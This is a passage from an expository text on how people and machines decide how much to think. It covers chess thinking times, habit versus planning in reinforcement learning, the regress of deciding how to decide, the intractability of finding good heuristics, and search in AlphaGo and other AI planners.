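People also have to decide which decisions are worth planning. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied this using 519 million moves from 12.49 million games on the website Lichess. Each player has a clock and loses if it runs out, so time spent on one move leaves less for later ones. The researchers excluded the first 14 moves of each game, counting both sides, because players often know their openings by heart.

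To measure how much thinking could help in a position, they used the chess engine Stockfish. A search one move deep stood in for choosing without planning. A search 15 moves deep, at which Stockfish plays above grandmaster level, stood in for the truth. If m₁ is the move that the shallow search prefers and m* is the best move according to the deep search, the benefit of thinking is

ΔU = U(m*) − U(m₁)

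where U is the player's chance of winning after a move, based on the deep search. In one position, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that this lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so it offers an exchange of queens instead. If thinking raises the chance of winning from 30% to 70%, ΔU is 0.4. If both searches prefer the same move, ΔU is zero.

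Players thought longer when ΔU was larger under all 11 time limits studied. As ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in each case.

Players cannot know ΔU before they think, so the researchers also estimated the benefit a player could expect from thinking, which is high when several moves might turn out to be the best, even if the first instinct proves right. This expected benefit predicted thinking times better than ΔU did. Even when ΔU was zero and thinking did not change the best move, players spent longer on positions with a high expected benefit.

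Thinking time followed the benefit of thinking more closely among stronger players, although the difference was modest. This could have been an artefact if the shallow search resembled a strong player's first instinct more than a weak player's. The researchers therefore replaced the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players, and they still found the pattern.

The researchers also used the results of the games to work out, rather than assume, how a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down. Each further second of thought lowers that chance more than the last, and a second lowers it more when little time is left. Suppose that thinking for a time t lowers the chance by a(t/T)², where T is the time left and a is a constant. If the benefit of thinking is ΔU, the longest time worth spending is T√(ΔU/a), so a benefit four times as large justifies only twice as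 much thought. Players' times also rose more and more slowly as the benefit grew. Reaction times often rise in this way as a choice gets harder, so the curve alone is weak evidence that players respond to how much using time lowers their chance of winning. But this effect of time also explains why players think longer in games with more time, which difficulty alone does not explain.

An engine is an imperfect model of human thought. Stockfish picks the move a person actually played only 35% to 40% of the time. ΔU also treats thinking as all or nothing, whereas players probably decide whether to keep thinking based on what they have found so far. Russek and colleagues got similar results with other engines and other ways of choosing moves, and many errors cancel out over millions of positions. But ΔU is still a poor guide to what a particular player could have gained from thinking about a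 particular move.

The study also doesn't show whether players think for the right length of time overall. The researchers converted the engine's search times into human ones by multiplying them by an adjustable factor, which they set at 20,000, so they could compare the shapes of the curves but not the amount of thinking.

Players thought for different amounts of time depending on the length of the game, even when the position and the time left were the same. This clearly departed from the best policy, under which game length should make no difference. Players also responded less to the time left than they should have, and they moved fastest at the start and end of a game, though the policy calls for the longest thought when the clock is full. Familiar openings may explain the quick start. To explain the effect of game length, Russek and colleagues suggest that players may remember how much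 time a given benefit from thinking is usually worth under each time limit, and reuse that figure instead of working it out again for every move.

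## Habit and planning as two ways of choosing an action

A chess player who remembers how much thinking usually helps can use that memory instead of calculating the benefit again. People can choose actions in the same way. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, distinguishes two ways of choosing. In model-free control, an agent chooses using stored values learned from past rewards. In model-based control, it simulates the consequences of its possible actions. Many psychologists and neuroscientists use model-free control to explain habit and model-based control to explain planning.

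### Two ways to walk home

Suppose the renter has moved into her flat and passes the same junction every evening. If she turns left, she reaches a bakery and buys a pastry, which is worth 10 to her. If she turns right, she reaches a stall and buys fruit, which is worth 6.

Under model-free control, she stores a number Q for each action, which estimates the reward from that action and whatever follows it. After each action she revises the number:

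Q ← Q + α(r + Q′ − Q)

Here r is the immediate reward, Q′ is the stored value of the action she takes next (zero if there is none), and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better things went than she expected.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the stored value of buying a pastry is 4. She buys one, gets 10, and raises the value to 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. Turning left brings no reward of its own, so its value rises only because the value of buying has risen. If turning left has a value of 3, the next evening that value becomes 3 + 0.5 × (0 + 7 − 3) = 5. If she keeps trying both directions, the value of turning left will end up close to 10 and the value of turning right close to 6, and she can then choose by comparing the two.

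Under model-based control, she instead remembers where each turn leads and what she can buy there. At the junction, she works out that left leads to a pastry worth 10 and right to fruit worth 6. This calculation is easy here, but it takes more work with each additional step or option.

Now her doctor tells her to give up wheat, so a pastry is worth nothing to her. If she plans, she uses the new value at once and turns right that evening. If she relies on habit, she turns left, because she has stored only the number 10 and not the fact that it came from pastries. Buying a worthless pastry that evening lowers the stored value of buying to 5, but the stored value of turning left stays at 10. It falls to 7.5 on the second evening and to 5 on the third, and on the fourth she turns right.

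Rats show both patterns. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. Researchers then made the food unattractive by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. They tested the rats without delivering any food, so the rats could not learn from new results. Rats with moderate training pressed the lever much less than before, but rats with extensive training kept pressing.

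Brain damage can remove either pattern. Rats with damage to part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still responded to the change in the food after extensive training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats ignore the change. These results suggest that separate circuits support habit and planning, and that each can take over when the other is damaged.

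### Two rules for choosing between them

Daw and his collaborators proposed that the brain relies on whichever system, habit or planning, is more certain about an action's value. Both are uncertain at first, but the planning system learns more from each experience. In the habit system, a reward takes several attempts to affect the values of the earlier actions that led to it. However, each step of the planning system's search adds some error.

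Suppose that after long training the habit's estimates have a variance of 0.025, while the planner's have a variance of 0.01 plus 0.01 for each step it searches. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so planning has a variance of 0.03, and habit controls the action because its variance is lower. Going to the tray is one step from the food, so planning has a variance of 0.02 and stays in control. Rats' visits to the tray seem to stay sensitive to the value of the food after long training, although the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about lever pressing.

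Rats also stay sensitive to the food's value when two actions produce two different foods. Daw and colleagues explain that this spreads the rats' experience over more actions, so the habit is based on a smaller amount of recent evidence about each one. They also note that an agent can combine the systems by planning a limited number of steps ahead and using stored values beyond that, as many AI programs do.

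Daw's rule takes no account of whether a more exact value could change the choice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, instead compare the gain from planning with the time it takes. An agent should plan to find the value of action a when

VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent can expect to gain from knowing the action's true value. R̄ is the agent's average reward per second, and τ is the number of seconds planning takes. The right-hand side is the opportunity cost of planning.

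Suppose the renter's usual route is worth 10, and another is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. Knowing which would gain her 2 half the time, so the value of perfect information (VPI) is 1. Planning takes two seconds. If she earns 0.3 a second on average, she gives up 0.6 by planning, which is less than 1, so she should plan. If she earns 0.6 a second, she gives up 1.2, so she should follow her habit. Once experience has narrowed the other route's value to between 7 and 9, planning gains her nothing, because she would take her usual route anyway.

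In the researchers' simulation of the lever experiment, the agent was still planning after 40 training trials. When the food lost its value, the agent's chance of choosing the lever fell at once to 50%, the same as for its other action. After 240 trials, the agent was acting from habit and kept pressing the lever even when the food had lost its value. As rewards failed to arrive, its average reward fell, so taking time to plan meant giving up less reward. The values of its two actions also moved closer together, and eventually it started planning again.

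The rules make different predictions about an agent choosing between two levers that give different foods. Under Keramati's rule, the agent keeps planning if the foods are about equally good, because a small error could change which lever is better. It forms a habit if one food is much better. Under Daw's rule, the difference in value doesn't affect whether the agent plans or acts from habit. Keramati's rule also fits the observation that rats pause at junctions and look each way, but do so less after long training.

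Keramati's rule assumes that planning reveals the true value of an action, which is false if the agent's knowledge of the world is out of date. It also predicts that response times rise in proportion to the number of options, but people's response times rise more slowly, with the logarithm of that number.

### The two-step task

Researchers usually study these systems in people with a task that Daw and collaborators introduced in 2011. In a popular version, a player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of the planet's two aliens, which may give her a reward. Each alien's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

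The most informative trials are those in which the ship flies to the planet it visits less often. Suppose ship A takes the player to ship B's usual planet and she wins a reward there. If she relies on model-free control, she becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A led to a reward, whereas if she plans, she becomes more likely to choose B, because B is more likely to take her back to that planet.

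| Last flight | Result | Model-free control favours | Model-based control favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet | Reward | Same ship | Same ship |
| Usual planet | No reward | Other ship | Other ship |
| Less usual planet | Reward | Same ship | Other ship |
| Less usual planet | No reward | Other ship | Same ship |

People's choices mix the two patterns. Researchers describe the mixture with a weight w, which is 0 for pure model-free control and 1 for pure planning.

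Planning more does not always bring the better results that are supposed to justify the extra effort. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players with many different settings and found that those who planned more earned hardly any more. In their experiment with people, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.10, which could easily have arisen by chance.

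Part of the reason is that a player who chooses the wrong ship can win almost as often as one who chooses the right ship. If the best alien on one planet gives a reward 60% of the time and the best on the other gives one 50% of the time, a player wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% of the time with the right ship and 53% of the time with the wrong one.

Kool and colleagues identified five causes of the weak link between planning and earnings. The aliens' chances of paying out are too similar, and they change so slowly that habit can track them. Ships sometimes miss the planet the player planned to reach. With two aliens on each planet, both planets probably have a fairly good one. A single win or loss also reveals little about an alien's true chance of paying out. Fixing any one of these problems made little difference, but fixing all five strengthened the link about 230-fold.

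Their new task has two pairs of spaceships, and each trial offers one pair. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the purple one. Each planet has one alien, which gives a number of points that changes quickly. A player who plans can use what she learned on the red planet whichever pair she sees next, while model-free control has to learn about each pair separately. In this task, the correlation between planning and points earned was 0.55, and people planned more than in the original task.

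### Raising the stakes

People might have planned more because planning earned them more, but the new task also differed in other ways, such as letting players lose points. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) therefore varied the stakes within each task. A cue at the start of each trial showed players whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large.

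In the new task, with 98 people, the median planning weight was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. In the original task, with 100 people, the medians were 0.17 and 0.31, but the changes within individuals were too inconsistent to count as evidence of an increase. The model behind these figures also let the stakes affect how randomly people chose and how fast they learned. People chose less randomly at high stakes in both tasks, so players of the original task had noticed the stakes even though they did not reliably plan more.

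Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose that people learn how much habit and planning each earn in a particular task, and subtract a penalty for the effort of planning. Suppose planning earns 0.2 points more per trial than habit, and its effort is as bad as losing 0.5 points. Planning is not worthwhile at normal stakes, but it becomes worthwhile when the rewards are multiplied by five, because it then earns 1 point more than habit. If planning earns nothing extra, raising the stakes does not make it worthwhile. Their proposal resembles Lieder and Griffiths's account of how people choose among strategies.

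Daw's rule cannot explain the result, because larger rewards do not make either system more certain. Keramati's rule can explain why people plan more when the stakes rise, if they multiply the stored values by five before estimating the gain. But the rule assumes that planning reveals the truth, so it should then also predict more planning in the original task. Kool and colleagues also object that estimating the value of perfect information is itself demanding, which brings back the regress. However, Keramati and colleagues had already pointed out in 2011 that a simple formula gives this value without planning.

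Higher stakes do not improve every kind of control. People tend to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment, even when doing the opposite would be better for them. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports that higher stakes made people respond more slowly but did not weaken this tendency.

### Habits that look like plans

These results depend on the assumption that the pattern of choices reveals planning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can sometimes produce the same pattern. For example, a player might learn the rule "if I last won on the red planet, take ship A". After winning on the red planet by way of ship B, she would switch to A, just as a planner would. She would do so because she had learned that A tends to win in that situation,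 without thinking about where A goes.

Experimenters can rule this out by swapping the ships' usual destinations from time to time, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A planner who notices the swap can adjust their choice at once, while a player who follows the rule now ends up on the wrong planet.

The destinations in the stakes experiments stayed the same, so players could have learned such rules there too. A rule that takes no effort would not explain why its influence grew with the stakes in the new task, but a rule that takes some effort to remember and apply could. The experiments are therefore evidence that people use a more demanding method when the stakes are higher, but weaker evidence that this method is planning. Russek and colleagues add that most tests of when people plan have used simple tasks like these and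 have assumed, rather than measured, how demanding the computation is.

The match between habits and model-free learning is also open to doubt, and Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call it tenuous. A model-free agent repeats an action because it brought rewards, but a habit might grow simply through repetition. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people had 600 milliseconds to respond, and models in which a habit grew stronger with each repetition fitted their behaviour better than models without this feature. At least half of the participants also adjusted the habit's influence according to whether it suited their current goal, so habit did not fully control their responses even under a short deadline.

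### How many systems are worth having

An agent could have many more than two ways of choosing an action. With more of them, it can match its thinking more closely to each decision, but it also has to choose among more ways of thinking.

Suppose the ideal time to spend on a person's decisions is spread evenly between 0 and 40 minutes, and every minute too many or too few costs her 1 point. If she has only one setting, 20 minutes, she will be off by 10 minutes on average. With two settings, 10 and 30 minutes, she will be off by 5. Now suppose each extra setting adds 3 points to the cost of choosing between them:

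| Settings | Loss from poor fit | Cost of choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 9 | 11.5 |

Two settings are best here. If the ideal time ranged up to 160 minutes, four would be best, and if each extra setting added 6 points instead of 3, one would be best.

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) analysed this trade-off in *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* and found that the best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to decide which system to use. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best design has a fast system that does not deliberate at all and a slower, more accurate one that does. Their 2017 paper, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, reported a similar result for both single choices between two options and planning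 over several steps.

This shows why two systems could be a good design, but not that people have exactly two. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* explains the division differently, by a preference for rules with short descriptions. Psychologists also disagree about whether there are two kinds of process. Wim De Neys has argued that experiments cannot settle the question. *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* replies that this is true only of the traditional debate, over whether all thought shares the same defining properties.

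In Daw's theory, the fast habit system and the slow planning system pursue the same rewards, and a practised habit can be more accurate than a long calculation. In Milli's analysis, the fast system makes more mistakes, but an agent may still do best to use it when avoiding those mistakes would take too much thought. Popular accounts of fast and slow thinking, by contrast, often treat the fast system as the source of our mistakes and the slow one as the remedy. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the names System 1 and System 2 familiar. System 1 is also broader than model-free control, since it includes snap judgements when a person has no past rewards to draw on.

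The two systems can also work together. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a design called Dyna, in which an agent uses its model of the world to imagine experiences, then updates its stored values as if those experiences had been real. It can do this while it is idle. If the renter imagines the walk to the bakery three times after seeing her doctor, the stored value of turning left will fall to 5, and she will go to the fruit stall out of habit that same evening.

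## How an agent comes to have good strategies

The renter improved her habit by imagining the walk to the bakery, but she could have spent the same time imagining other walks that would have taught her nothing. To think well, an agent needs good ways of choosing what to think about, but if it has to work these out by thinking, it seems to need them already.

### Deciding how to decide

Critics of resource rationality raise this regress. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Her options include amounts to save, ways of thinking about savings, ways of choosing a way of thinking, and so on without end.

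Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, calls the original problem P. F(P) is the same problem with the effort of solving P taken into account, so the renter has to decide how long to think about the flats as well as which one to take. But solving F(P) takes effort too, and including that effort gives F(F(P)). Someone who can't find the best answer to P is unlikely to find the best answer to F(P), which is often more complicated.

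Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to show that theorists can still describe such a person as choosing the best option. Suppose a man can take either $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a 500-digit number he can see is not prime, and nothing if it is. He has all the facts but doesn't know what follows from them, so Lipman treats him as uncertain. He could choose now, start calculating, or buy a book of algorithms. He is uncertain about these options too, since he doesn't know how long the calculation will take or whether the book will help.

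Lipman asked whether a theorist could ever complete the list of options, so that it included every way the man could reduce his uncertainty about anything on it. Adding even infinitely many levels of thinking is generally not enough. The man could plan to do one calculation about the first level, one about the second, and so on for ever, and this plan belongs to none of the levels. The theorist then has to add such plans, along with new ways of thinking about them. Lipman proved that the list eventually stops growing, provided that no single calculation gives the man too much information. The man then chooses the option on the completed list that looks best to him.

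Only the theorist goes through all these levels. The proof therefore shows that we can say without contradiction that a person has limited rationality and picks the decision procedure that seems best to him, but it does not show that the procedure is good. Lipman takes the way things look to the person as given, accepts that the person may be badly wrong, and gives no method for constructing the list. Thorstad objects that each further level takes more effort to think about and soon brings less benefit, so a problem with infinitely many levels hardly resembles anything a bounded agent faces. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* discusses the regress as part of a broader challenge to the assumption that anyone who optimises is rational.

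Conlisk concluded that something other than optimisation, such as learning, has to end the regress. He advised economists to model only P and F(P), and to assume that people think for the best length of time if they would reach that length gradually through experience. This requires conditions that Conlisk called delicate: the problems must stay hard enough for thinking to matter, the best length of time must be the same for each problem, and people must find it.

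Most psychologists also answer the regress by supposing that people learn or inherit their ways of choosing. If the renter spends ten minutes on every such choice because this has worked before, she doesn't need to calculate how long to spend. Lieder and Griffiths describe how researchers gave up the idea that people do an explicit cost-benefit analysis, which would usually take too long, and turned to models that learn directly from experience. Children, for example, gradually choose efficient methods of mental arithmetic more often.

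### Learning which computations are worthwhile

Reinforcement learning can change how an agent thinks in the same way that it changes how an agent acts. In the earlier example, a renter chose between flat A, worth 10, and flat B, worth either 4 or 14. Working out B's heating charges raised the renter's average result from 10 to 12, not counting the effort of the calculation.

Suppose she faces many choices like this and does the calculation with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is a number that experience can change. After each choice, she updates w as follows:

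w ← w + α(R − R̄)(1 − p) if she did the calculation

w ← w − α(R − R̄)p if she did not

R is the value of the flat she took minus a penalty for any thinking, R̄ is her usual result, and α is a learning rate. If she did the calculation and the result was better than usual, she becomes more likely to do it next time. This is a simple case of REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992.

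On average, each choice changes w by α × p × (1 − p) × (2 − cost). The last factor is the value of computation, which she never has to work out. If the cost is 1 and α is 0.1, w at first rises by about 0.025 per choice, and p goes from 50% to 90% in roughly 130 choices. If the cost is 3, she gradually stops doing the calculation.

Learning is slow because individual results are misleading. Half the time, the calculation shows that B is worth only 4, so she takes A and ends up with 9, less than she would have got without thinking. That makes her less likely to calculate again, even though calculating is worthwhile on average. With a higher learning rate she would learn faster, but chance would also affect her more.

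She may also have to wait months to find out whether she chose well. To learn sooner, she can reward herself for useful information as soon as she gets it. If she was going to take A and the calculation shows that B is worth 14, her prospects improve by 4, so her reward is 4. If it shows that B is worth 4, her prospects don't improve and her reward is 0. The average reward is 2, which is what the calculation is worth, not counting the effort it takes.

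### What people learn about planning

In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) tested whether people learn how much to plan. They recruited 208 people for a version of Callaway and colleagues' spider task, in which players click to reveal the values of positions in a maze before they move. Each person played 35 rounds in one of four groups. In two groups the values lay between −6 and 6, and in the other two they were much larger, including a loss of 1,000. Players lost 1 or 5 points for each click.

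| Values | Fee per click | Average clicks per round | Change over the 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 5.69 | Rose |
| Large | 5 | 5.58 | Rose |
| Small | 1 | 2.59 | Fell |
| Small | 5 | 0.64 | Fell |

This pattern makes sense. When the values are small, revealing one position lets a player go there if its value is positive and elsewhere if it isn't, which gains about 2 points on average. That is worth a fee of 1 but not a fee of 5. When the values are large, a first click gains more than 150 points, so the difference between the fees hardly matters. Boredom might explain why people clicked less in two groups, but not why they clicked more in the others. The researchers left out 15 people who never clicked, but any who were in the group with small values and the high fee may have had good reason not to.

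In *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, He and Lieder (2023) investigated how people learn such things by fitting 86 models to data from 382 people. The data came from this experiment and another, in which it helped to look first at the nearest positions, at the farthest, or along whichever route seemed most promising. REINFORCE models best described an estimated 41% of people. Models in which people learn to predict the value of each computation best described 20%, and models in which people repeat their earlier planning steps best described 6%. A model with no learning best described the remaining third.

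Among the 224 people whose planning visibly changed, the share best described by REINFORCE rose to 47%, but the model without learning still best described a quarter. About two-fifths seemed to reward themselves for useful information. Gradual adjustment therefore seems to be the most common way of learning, though people differ a good deal.

People did not always learn the best strategy. Where it was best to follow the most promising route, they seemed to do so less often with practice, although this may reflect a flaw in the rule for classifying their strategies. Where planning brought little benefit, they ended up planning even less than was best for their scores. He and Lieder suggest that planning took effort that the click fees did not include. If so, people may have learned to plan the right amount given that effort, even though more planning would have earned more points.

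### Networks that learn to select computations

The models in these studies describe each planning step using more than 50 features that researchers chose in advance. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) tested whether an artificial neural network could learn to control its thinking without such a list. They used recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, so a network can keep track of information it has already received. At each step the network either acts or requests information, such as an estimate of one option's value, from a separate module, and each request carries a penalty.

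Training adjusted the network's connections to maximise its reward minus these penalties. The researchers then froze the connections, so a trained network could respond to a new problem only through changes in its internal activity.

The researchers first compared the networks with people choosing between two or three snacks, and with a mathematical model of the best way to make these choices. Each look at a snack gives a rough estimate of its value. The best strategy is to look at snacks whose value is still uncertain or that are close rivals for first place. People and networks both tended to turn to whichever snack they had looked at less. With three snacks, both soon looked less at the worst one. The researchers could also use a network's internal activity to recover, almost perfectly, the estimates and uncertainties that a Bayesian reasoner would have had at that point.

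Another comparison used recordings from macaques' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. While the monkeys chose between two pictures, activity there alternated between representing the value of one picture and the value of the other. The networks' activity alternated in a similar way. In both the monkeys and the networks, activity switched more times before a wrong choice than before a right one.

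In a planning task, people had 15 seconds to find a good route through a branching set of positions. Both people and the networks tended to extend the routes that had earned the most so far. Unlike the networks, people also looked back at the previous position more often than expected by chance. In a final task, both had to follow a loop of nine objects. When people started one object earlier, the same pattern of brain activity appeared after a delay, as if they were imagining one object at a time. The networks' activity shifted in the same way.

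Chen and colleagues point out that theories with a separate controller raise the question of what controls the controller. Their networks need no separate controller because the same activity stores what the network has learned and determines what it does next. After training, the network selects a computation without further calculation.

But the researchers themselves built the module that responds to requests, decided what a network could request, set the penalties and trained networks separately for each task. In the planning task, they also let the networks examine a position only after the one that leads to it. The study shows that a network can learn when to use a given set of computations, but it doesn't show how an animal could acquire a good set.

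### Why the search for good strategies is intractable

Like Lieder and Griffiths, Gigerenzer and his collaborators rely on evolution to explain how agents came to have good heuristics. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) argue that finding a good toolbox, or collection of heuristics, is itself an intractable problem. In 2020, Rich and colleagues extended the argument to resource-rational procedures and to minds made entirely of modules, specialised processes that each use only a little of the available information.

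They define the problem as follows. An agent may meet any situation s in a set S. A design C for its mind produces some action in each situation, and m(C, s) rates that action from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The task is to find a design of the permitted kind for which

(1/|S|) Σ m(C, s) ≥ v and cost(C) ≤ d

Here |S| is the number of situations, v is the average quality required, and d is the highest cost allowed. For a toolbox, each action is either satisfactory or not, so v is the share of situations the toolbox must handle satisfactorily.

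With ten possible actions and 40 events that may or may not occur, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes to search through, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. This number alone does not prove that the search is hard, because clever methods can search some enormous sets quickly.

The proofs translate known NP-hard problems into the problem of designing a mind. Suppose an animal should flee when any of 30 predators is near and otherwise stay where it is. It cannot recognise the predators, but it can respond to signals such as a smell or a rustle, each of which indicates that one of several predators is near. It has room for only five signals. To act correctly every time, it needs five that together cover all 30 predators.

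Choosing such a set is a covering problem, and covering problems are NP-hard in general. A fast method for designing toolboxes in every environment could also solve any covering problem, because any covering problem can be described as a set of predators and signals. Small cases are still easy, since there are only 142,506 ways to choose five signals from 30, but there are about 3 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 50 from 300.

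Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good toolbox remains intractable even if one certainly exists, and even if the toolbox contains just one heuristic. Adapting a toolbox is also intractable, even when the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. Any environment can be built up through such small changes, so an agent that could always adapt quickly to each one could also quickly find a toolbox for the whole environment, which is impossible if P and NP differ. A small change in the environment may require redesigning the whole toolbox.

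Classical rationality avoids this difficulty. Evolution could produce an optimal planner by supplying only a short program that goes through every combination of actions and possible situations and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The same program works in every environment, so evolution doesn't have to search for strategies that suit each one. But the animal would have to carry out an intractable calculation and couldn't finish it in time to act, so this result doesn't support optimal planning as a description of real minds. It does show that theories can make decisions easy for the agent by leaving the hard work to evolution, and that they still have to explain how evolution does it.

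### Replies to the proofs

Evolution and learning only have to produce improvements, not find the best strategies. Rich and colleagues answer that their proofs don't require perfection either, since they hold for any fixed standard above zero. But even a low standard can be hard to meet, because the proofs cover environments in which no toolbox can do better than the standard, so meeting it means finding the best toolbox. Where some toolboxes do much better than the standard, step-by-step improvement may be enough to meet it.

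An animal can build a good set of signals by adding one at a time, always choosing the signal that reveals the most predators not yet covered. Suppose some set of five signals reveals all 30 predators. At least one of those signals must reveal six or more, so the animal's first choice does too. In the worst case, 24 predators remain, and because the same five signals cover them, some signal must reveal at least five of these. By the same reasoning, the next three choices add at least four, three and three. The animal ends up detecting at least 21 of the 30 predators without ever searching through sets of signals.

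This works because each signal helps by itself. In other environments, an agent may need to make several changes together, each of which would be harmful alone. Step-by-step improvement then stops early, and Rich and colleagues point out that the result can fall arbitrarily far short of the standard. Their proofs are therefore compatible with the modest claim that people have better strategies than their ancestors had, but are a more serious problem for the claim that people's strategies are reliably close to the best trade-off between quality and effort.

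If P and NP differ, most computer scientists expect that even random search cannot reliably solve NP-hard problems quickly. This counts against another reply, that a theorem about algorithms does not apply to evolution because evolution works by chance and has no goal. Evolution could have been lucky, but Rich and colleagues compare this explanation to seeing a coin land tails 100 times in a row and concluding that it was fair. We would do better to look for something about the coin that made tails likely. Evolution would also have to be lucky repeatedly, because environments keep changing. Rich and colleagues add that cultural evolution faces the same limits, so passing strategies between generations does not remove the difficulty.

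People have some excellent heuristics. To catch a ball, for example, they can run so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, instead of calculating where the ball will land. Rich and colleagues reply that such examples cover only a small part of what people do, and that researchers chose both the heuristics and the tasks. A heuristic may also be hard to find even in an environment where it works well. If famous players usually win, betting on the famous player is a good rule, but this does not explain how anyone came to use it.

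The hard cases may rarely occur in real life. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility, but they want theorists to say which features of real environments exclude the hard cases, and then to prove that the remaining problem is tractable. This is a fair demand, because a defender of optimal planning could also say that the hard cases never arise, so without details the claim gives no reason to prefer heuristics. Experiments such as the spider task don't provide those details, since people had to learn only a few patterns in a small maze, and the proofs are about how difficulty grows as problems get larger.

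Rich and colleagues doubt that evolution alone has made all thinking tractable. They find it more plausible that evolution is partly responsible and has left people able to put together their own strategies, in a world that tends to present them with problems they can solve. They accept that this is not yet an explanation, and that formal analysis is needed to show which features of the world would make the search for strategies tractable.

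## AI systems that vary how much they reason

People's strategies evolved without a designer, whereas engineers can choose a machine's strategies, train it on millions of problems and copy the result. Engineers still have to decide how much the machine should compute before it acts.

### Which limits machines share with people

Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits. People live for less than a million hours, so they have to learn from little data. Each person has only one brain to think with. People also can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they teach, write and divide up their work.

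Machines can avoid each of these limits. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens of text, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to read aloud. Engineers can also add processors and copy what one machine has learned to any number of others.

People and computers solve a Rubik's cube differently. Any scrambled cube can be solved in twenty moves or fewer, and a computer can look up the shortest solution in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and rely on subgoals, such as finishing one side first. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could see no subgoal behind them. Griffiths argues that an agent with enough computing power doesn't need subgoals because it can plan all the way to the end.

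Few agents have that much power. In the chess example, a computer a thousand times as fast can plan only two moves further in the same time. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people most when they face all three limits at once. A space probe, for example, has little electricity, must often act before instructions can reach it, and can exchange little data with Earth. A chatbot can draw on a whole data centre, but each token it writes still adds expense and delay, so its designers must also weigh these against quality.

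### A quick response combined with search

Programs that play board games have long combined a learned response with planning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used two kinds of neural network, neither of which looked ahead. One estimated the probability that a strong player would choose each legal move in a position. The other estimated the chance of winning from a position.

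AlphaGo then searched a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated chance of winning in the lines the search has already tried through a move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.50, so that move scores 0.57. It has tried another 15 times, with P = 0.3 and Q = 0.45. That move scores 0.64, so the search tries it next. A move with P = 0.001 that it has never tried scores only 0.01. The network's quick response therefore prunes the tree, and the estimated chance of winning lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

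AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, also used search to improve its quick response. DeepMind repeatedly trained the network to imitate the moves that search had chosen, which made later searches better. DeepMind rated the program at 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 without it, a gap that means the version without search would almost never beat the version with it. During training, however, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move, even the obvious ones.

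In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to decide when planning is worth the delay. Their agent has to reach a goal as soon as possible. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning takes half a unit for each step of the plan, so a 10-step plan takes 5 units to make and 10 to carry out. Reacting takes no extra time but may lead the agent in the wrong direction.

The quick response came from four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the networks were usually less certain or disagreed more, and the controller used this as a warning. The controller also received the distance to the goal, its previous choice, and the same information from its last few decisions. It could then react once or make a short, medium or long plan.

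| Task | Time with controller | Always reacting | Best fixed plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
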